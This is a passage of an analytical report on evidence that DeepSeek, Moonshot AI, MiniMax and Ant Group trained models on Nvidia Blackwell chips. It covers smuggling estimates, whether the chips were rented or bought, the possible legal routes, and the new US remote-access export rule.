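*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an earlier comparison of trade records by Juniewicz, found a smaller gap on a single route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is nearly four times the cost of 12,000 chips at $70,000 each.

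#### Smuggled and rented chips together

Grunewald uses the broadest definition, which is also the closest to the kind of access that DePue's method detects. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The rest comes from legal imports and domestic chips, which Epoch AI's figures imply came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. "Almost half" would therefore mean about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of smuggled and remotely used chips.

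The amount was probably larger by November 2026, when Grunewald was writing. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026) cites the South China Morning Post for an estimate that foreign cloud services give China the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for smuggling gives about 1.7 million, though estimates from different sources may not be fully compatible.

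| Estimate | What it counts | H100-equivalents | 12,000 Blackwell chips (30,000 H100-equivalents) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's plan, March 2026 | One cluster in Malaysia | 90,000 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 | Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 4.5% (2–10%) |
| SemiAnalysis, November 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | 1.2–2.1 million | 1.4–2.5% |
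| Grunewald, November 2026 | Smuggled and remotely used chips | 1.1–1.7 million | 1.8–2.7% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | All AI computing power in China | About 2 million | 1.5% |

The percentages compare sizes, and most are not true shares, because the five runs took place partly after 2025 and the companies may have used chips outside China. Using the best estimate for each run instead would make the percentages about half to three quarters as large. Even the upper limit of 22,000 chips is about 8% of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling.

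The 12,000 Blackwell chips look more substantial next to China's own chip production than next to American production. On the Hudson Institute's website, Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. If each of the 12,000 counts as one B300, they equal 7.5% to 19% of Huawei's output for the year and less than 0.2% of American output.

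## What the estimate shows about each company's access

If the estimate is roughly right, each of the four companies was able to use hundreds or thousands of Blackwell chips for several weeks or months. Unemployment Labs claims only that the companies had access to the chips, not that they own them. It states that the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got to use them, or whether anyone violated US export controls.

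| How a Chinese developer might get Blackwell chips | Owner | Location | US licence needed at the time of the five runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a foreign company in Malaysia | Foreign company | Outside China | Generally not |
| Buying chips and installing them in Thailand | Developer | Outside China | Yes |
| Buying smuggled chips | Developer | China | Yes |
| Renting smuggled chips from a Chinese data centre | Chinese operator | China | Yes, for shipping the chips |

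The fingerprint would be the same in all four cases, and so would the number of chips.

The estimate indicates that if a company trained its model on Blackwell, it would have needed more than a handful of test units. The fingerprint alone can't show how many chips a company needed.

### US law at the time of the training runs

Until November 2026, US export controls applied to shipping a chip but generally not to using it over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a data centre could therefore sell remote access to customers in countries where sending the chips would have required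 a licence. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, gives the example of chips in Johor, Malaysia, that are "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

The rules for buying chips were stricter. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the new rule, exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The requirement therefore covered chips for a Chinese developer's own servers in Thailand, as well as chips for a Singaporean intermediary that ultimately belonged to a Chinese company.

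Renting also carried some legal risk. US rules prohibit anyone from knowingly using illegally exported hardware, so whether a rental was lawful depended on how the operator had obtained its chips. BIS also makes claims in the new rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls these claims "significant but contestable".

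A January 2025 rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide also complicated matters. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it until November 2026. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether some parts that restated older guidance still applied.

Even so, all four developers could probably rent Blackwell chips legally from a foreign company when they trained these models, although it was illegal to sell them the chips without a licence.

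### Three ways to get a few thousand linked chips

#### Renting abroad

A developer that rents chips abroad signs a contract with a data-centre operator, which buys the servers and connects them. The developer's engineers log in from China, copy over the training text and start the run. Twenty trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up 80 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 18 hours. The finished weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 take up less than 6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending them back takes little more than an hour.

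Chinese companies commonly use data centres abroad. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

#### Using an intermediary

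Building a cluster takes a lot of money up front, and manufacturers may be wary of dealing directly with Chinese customers. An intermediary such as Megaspeed, which rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others, can solve both problems. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* puts the value of the Nvidia chips in such intermediaries' data centres at billions of dollars.

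An intermediary makes it harder to tell lawful rental from smuggling. The manufacturer receives an order from a company in Singapore or Malaysia and may not know who will use the servers or whether they will stay where the buyer first installs them. The US government suspects Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China as well as renting them out.

#### Smuggling

A smuggler needs a buyer outside China who can order servers without a licence. Someone then ships them to China, whole or in parts. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported in late November that the equipment installed at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Chinese data centre, included a GB300 NVL72 rack. Huang is a former senior executive of Megaspeed.

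The discovery shows that even Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems reach China. But one such rack holds only 72 chips, and Kimi K3 would have needed 28 to 42 racks. Nothing connects the site to any of the four companies.

#### Does the size of the clusters favour one route?

The table converts the per-run best estimates into racks of 72 chips or servers of eight, depending on the class of Blackwell chip.

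| Training run | Chips | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 125–188 servers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 28–35 racks |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 28–42 racks |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 63–75 servers |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 15–23 racks |

All of these clusters are small enough for any of the three routes. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have about 500 racks, and one alleged smuggling case involved about 80,000 chips.

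The type of hardware is slightly more informative than the number of chips. A 72-chip rack weighs more than a tonne, needs liquid cooling and relies on thousands of copper cables, so it is harder to take apart and rebuild than a set of eight-chip servers. This makes renting somewhat more likely for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Ling-3.1-flash. The argument is weak because there is a rack at the Yangtze River Delta site. In DeepSeek's case, it also conflicts with reports that the chips were in China.

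Renting also makes more financial sense, at least for start-ups. Unemployment Labs estimates that the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million to buy. If that price is spread over four years of use, the Kimi K3 run accounts for about $9 million of it, so renting would be far cheaper than buying even at several times that amount. A company that trains models all year has more reason to buy.

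### What the evidence shows for each company

The outside evidence is much stronger for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI than for the other two companies.

| Company | Blackwell chips, per-run set | Evidence from before DePue's report | Alleged location |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3,000–4,000 for two models | A news investigation and an unnamed US official | China |
| Moonshot AI | 2,000–3,000 | A White House adviser and news reports | Partly Thailand |
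| MiniMax | 500–600 | None known | None |
| Ant Group | 1,100–1,650 | None known | None |

#### DeepSeek

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with "several thousand" Blackwell chips. Eleven months later, DePue's per-run estimates for the two V4 models came to 3,000 to 4,000 chips. The agreement is encouraging but imprecise, because "several thousand" could mean anything from about 2,000 to 9,000 and may include chips that DeepSeek used for experiments. The reported number also fits the higher set of figures, in which V4-Pro alone needed about 3,000.

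This was the report that smugglers had brought the chips into China in pieces, which Nvidia called far-fetched.

A senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the official believed the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, while DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond.

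The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing the model. DePue found such a trace in both V4 models, so DeepSeek either didn't try to remove the traces or missed this one. It may not have known that anyone could identify the chip class from the weights.

If The Information and the official are right, someone almost certainly broke US export law. Nobody has reported a licence for Blackwell exports to China, and an administration official told Reuters that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China", according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing. DeepSeek may also have broken the law if it knew where the chips came from.

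However, both accounts rely on anonymous sources and may not be independent. The Information's sources could have had access to the same intelligence as the official, or the official could have been repeating The Information's report. DePue's findings make it more likely that both accounts were right about the type of chip, but they don't show where DeepSeek used it, because training V4 in Inner Mongolia or in Malaysia could have produced the same weights.

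#### Moonshot AI

White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged on the record in summer 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. According to Sizov, Kratsios cited US intelligence.

Saleem and Ferreira both describe a mixture of Moonshot's own Blackwell chips and others abroad. Anyone who supplied Moonshot with its own GB300s needed a licence, even if the servers stood outside China, but renting chips in Thailand from a company without a Chinese parent was probably legal.

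The US government has not published the intelligence, so nobody outside the government can tell how many of K3's estimated 2,000 to 3,000 chips fall into each category. The higher figure of about 4,500 does not show the breakdown either.

Moonshot probably didn't use both groups of chips as a single cluster, unless its own servers were also in Thailand. The chips in a training run have to combine their results after every batch, and a long-distance connection would slow this down badly. Moonshot more likely did most of the main run at one site and used the other for experiments or post-training. It could also have moved a saved copy of the model from one site to the other partway through. If most of the run, the best-known in the estimate, took place on rented chips in Thailand, it may not have broken any US rule.

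Unemployment Labs notes that Moonshot disclosed using H800 chips for Kimi K2 and K2.5 but gave no such details for K3. The omission is suspicious but far from an admission of illegal access, because a company that rents chips legally might also withhold these details to protect its supplier from political pressure.

Moonshot seems to have had more than one kind of Blackwell chip, and possibly more than one source of them, because the new part of Kimi K2.7-Code matches a different class of Blackwell chip than K3 does. Moonshot may have needed just one server to create that part, so this is little evidence of how many chips it could use in total.

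#### MiniMax and Ant Group

Before 12 November, nobody appears to have publicly alleged that MiniMax or Ant Group used Blackwell chips. Neither company seems to have replied to DePue's findings. The only evidence against them is therefore the fingerprint, but DePue did not reproduce their starting values on a physical Blackwell chip.

Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covered MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and three other companies, and found that Chinese AI developers still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. This general finding makes it less likely that MiniMax used a specially configured AMD chip, but Hopper chips would explain the postings as well as Blackwell chips would.

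MiniMax also needed the fewest chips of the four companies, 500 to 600, which is close to the number the developers of South Korea's A.X K2 had. A rental of that size would not stand out among a large operator's contracts, and buying smuggled servers for a single run of two or three months would make little sense if MiniMax could legally rent servers instead.

Ant Group is less constrained by money. At $70,000 each, the estimated 1,100 to 1,650 chips for Ling-3.1-flash would cost $77 million to $116 million, which the company behind Alipay could afford. No public evidence indicates whether it bought or rented them. The estimate is less certain than the one for MiniMax, because Ant Group may have built the model partly from older weights.

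### The developers that still match Hopper

Blackwell does not seem to have become the standard chip for Chinese AI. Only four of the ten Chinese developers named in DePue's main findings have a model that matches it. Models from five of the others, including Alibaba and Tencent, still match Hopper.

Alibaba and Tencent are among the richest companies in the group, so if any Chinese company with enough money could easily get Blackwell chips, these two would probably have trained their newest models on them. They apparently did not, which is some evidence that access is still limited, or at least that the chips are not convenient enough to replace existing Hopper clusters.

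A company whose published model matches Hopper chips may still have Blackwell chips. DePue can examine only published weights, and a company may keep its strongest model private. It may also use its newest chips for experiments or for serving users. After the new US rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access to advanced computing could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model, according to Kok and colleagues. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Both companies evidently expected to use restricted chips in the future, whatever they had used for their latest open models.

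Companies also use different hardware for different models. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (Hugging Face, 2026) examined hardware disclosures for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May. It found only one notable developer, Zhipu, that reported using Huawei's Ascend chips, yet Zhipu's newest readable model matches Hopper.

A developer with a Hopper match could have trained entirely on smuggled H100s, because the H100 and the H800 leave the same fingerprint. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until October 2023, but it needed a licence for the H100 throughout the period when these companies were building their models. A developer with a Blackwell match could have rented every chip lawfully.

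### Responses to the findings

As of early December, neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government appears to have commented publicly on DePue's report, and none of the four companies seems to have confirmed or denied its conclusions.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) describes the testimony as an admission that chip smuggling to China continues. By contrast, Nvidia's reply about DeepSeek a year earlier was dismissive, but that reply was about one particular scheme. Huang could accept that smuggling exists without accepting that DeepSeek's chips came from it.

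BIS announced its rule on remote access three days after DePue published the report, but the rule was probably not a response to it. TechSpot reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury and other agencies had pressed for months for action on chip exports, and that the Commerce Department had stood in the way. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end.

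### What the November rule changes

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, after all five models in the estimate had come out. It does not make earlier rentals illegal, but it would affect most attempts to repeat these training runs.

Suppliers now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after receiving the chips. BIS will decide on applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

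Under a separate requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to China. Moonshot's alleged supply is in Thailand, one of the countries with the tightest new restrictions.

#### How the threshold compares with the five runs

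"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. A B200 has 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 units, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. A GB200 has 40,000, so 300 reach it. It takes even fewer B300s or GB300s, which are faster in 4-bit arithmetic.

All of DePue's best estimates are above these limits, including the 500 to 600 chips for MiniMax-M3. Splitting a run between two sites would not bring it under the limits, because BIS adds together data centres that work as a single linked system, according to Morrison Foerster.

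But the threshold limits the size of a cluster, not how long a customer can use it, so a developer could stay below the threshold and train more slowly. The table is based on the same amount of computation as the per-run estimates, run on 330 B200s or 300 GB200s.

| Training run | Approximate chip-months | Time needed just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,000 | 6 months |
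| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,800 | 16 months |
| Kimi K3 | 6,000 | 20 months |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1,400 | 4 months |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 3,300 | 11 months |

A four-month run would be inconvenient but feasible for MiniMax, while a 20-month run would leave a model like K3 badly outdated before it was finished. The rule therefore hinders the largest models much more than smaller ones, provided that an operator outside the five named countries will rent to Chinese customers.

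Suppliers seem to be more cautious than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues also write that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Bankers have also paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to Kok and colleagues.

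Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, said Moonshot and MiniMax are among the most vulnerable companies because they would have to rent capacity inside China from their rivals. DeepSeek would not find it easy to switch to Chinese chips, because buyers like it wait more than a year for the latest ones.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

The new rule still depends on BIS's power over hardware. A data centre that provided significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs more American chips every year, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

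The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access, so it could require a licence even when nobody ships or transfers a chip. Patel and colleagues wrote on 12 November that the bill had passed the House of Representatives and that it or something similar would probably move forward. Until such a law takes effect, BIS has to control Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres mainly through the businesses that supply those data centres with chips.
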